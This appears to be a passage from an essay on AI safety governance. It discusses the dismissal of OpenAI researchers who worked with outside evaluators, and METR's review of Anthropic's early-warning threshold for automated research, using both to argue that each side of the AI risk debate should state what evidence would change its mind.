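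Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. They say he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked IT staff to remove that access. The three say she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

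These accounts conflict less than they seem. OpenAI may have had a legitimate rule about confidential information, and Korbak may have sincerely thought his messages complied with it. To judge the case, an outsider would need to read the rule and the messages, and know how OpenAI had treated employees who disclosed similar information for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to publish personnel records. The researchers' letter is not a neutral account either, since they have reputations to defend.

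Whatever OpenAI's motive was, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former coworkers had become afraid to speak and no longer knew what the company allowed. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or give evaluators much narrower access. OpenAI chose METR as an assessor in November, so the fear that it would end that work proved wrong. The rule about approved employees is consistent with narrower access, though a company worried about leaks might have made that rule anyway.

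### Saying what would change one's mind

Robert Kehoe promised that the makers of leaded petrol would withdraw it if anyone proved it a hazard. He seemed to be saying what would change his mind, but he did not say how much evidence would be enough. A useful answer to "What would change your mind?" is a result that somebody else could obtain.

Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to explain away an unwelcome result, but only if outsiders can see enough data to tell when its models have crossed it. Anthropic's "early warning threshold" for the automation of research is an attempt to do this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

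Opponents of regulation can also say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Martin Casado, for example, could name a test result that would convince him that AI adds serious new dangers. People who asked in 2024 for evidence of danger outside the laboratory can fairly reply that the break-ins of 2026 were far too small to justify strict rules, provided they say how serious an incident would have to be. If they ask for something worse after each incident, they are probably not waiting for evidence.

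Critics who say that talk of catastrophe diverts attention can reasonably object that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measured readers' opinions, not officials' priorities. They could then say which records would count against their claim. For instance, if regulators' spending on discrimination cases had held steady or risen since 2023, that would be evidence that talk of extinction had not displaced such work. Gyges at least names a standard that METR could try to meet, the independence that the law requires of an auditor.

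Advocates of caution face the same demand, and METR's review in May shows how an organization that studies catastrophic risk can meet it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field.
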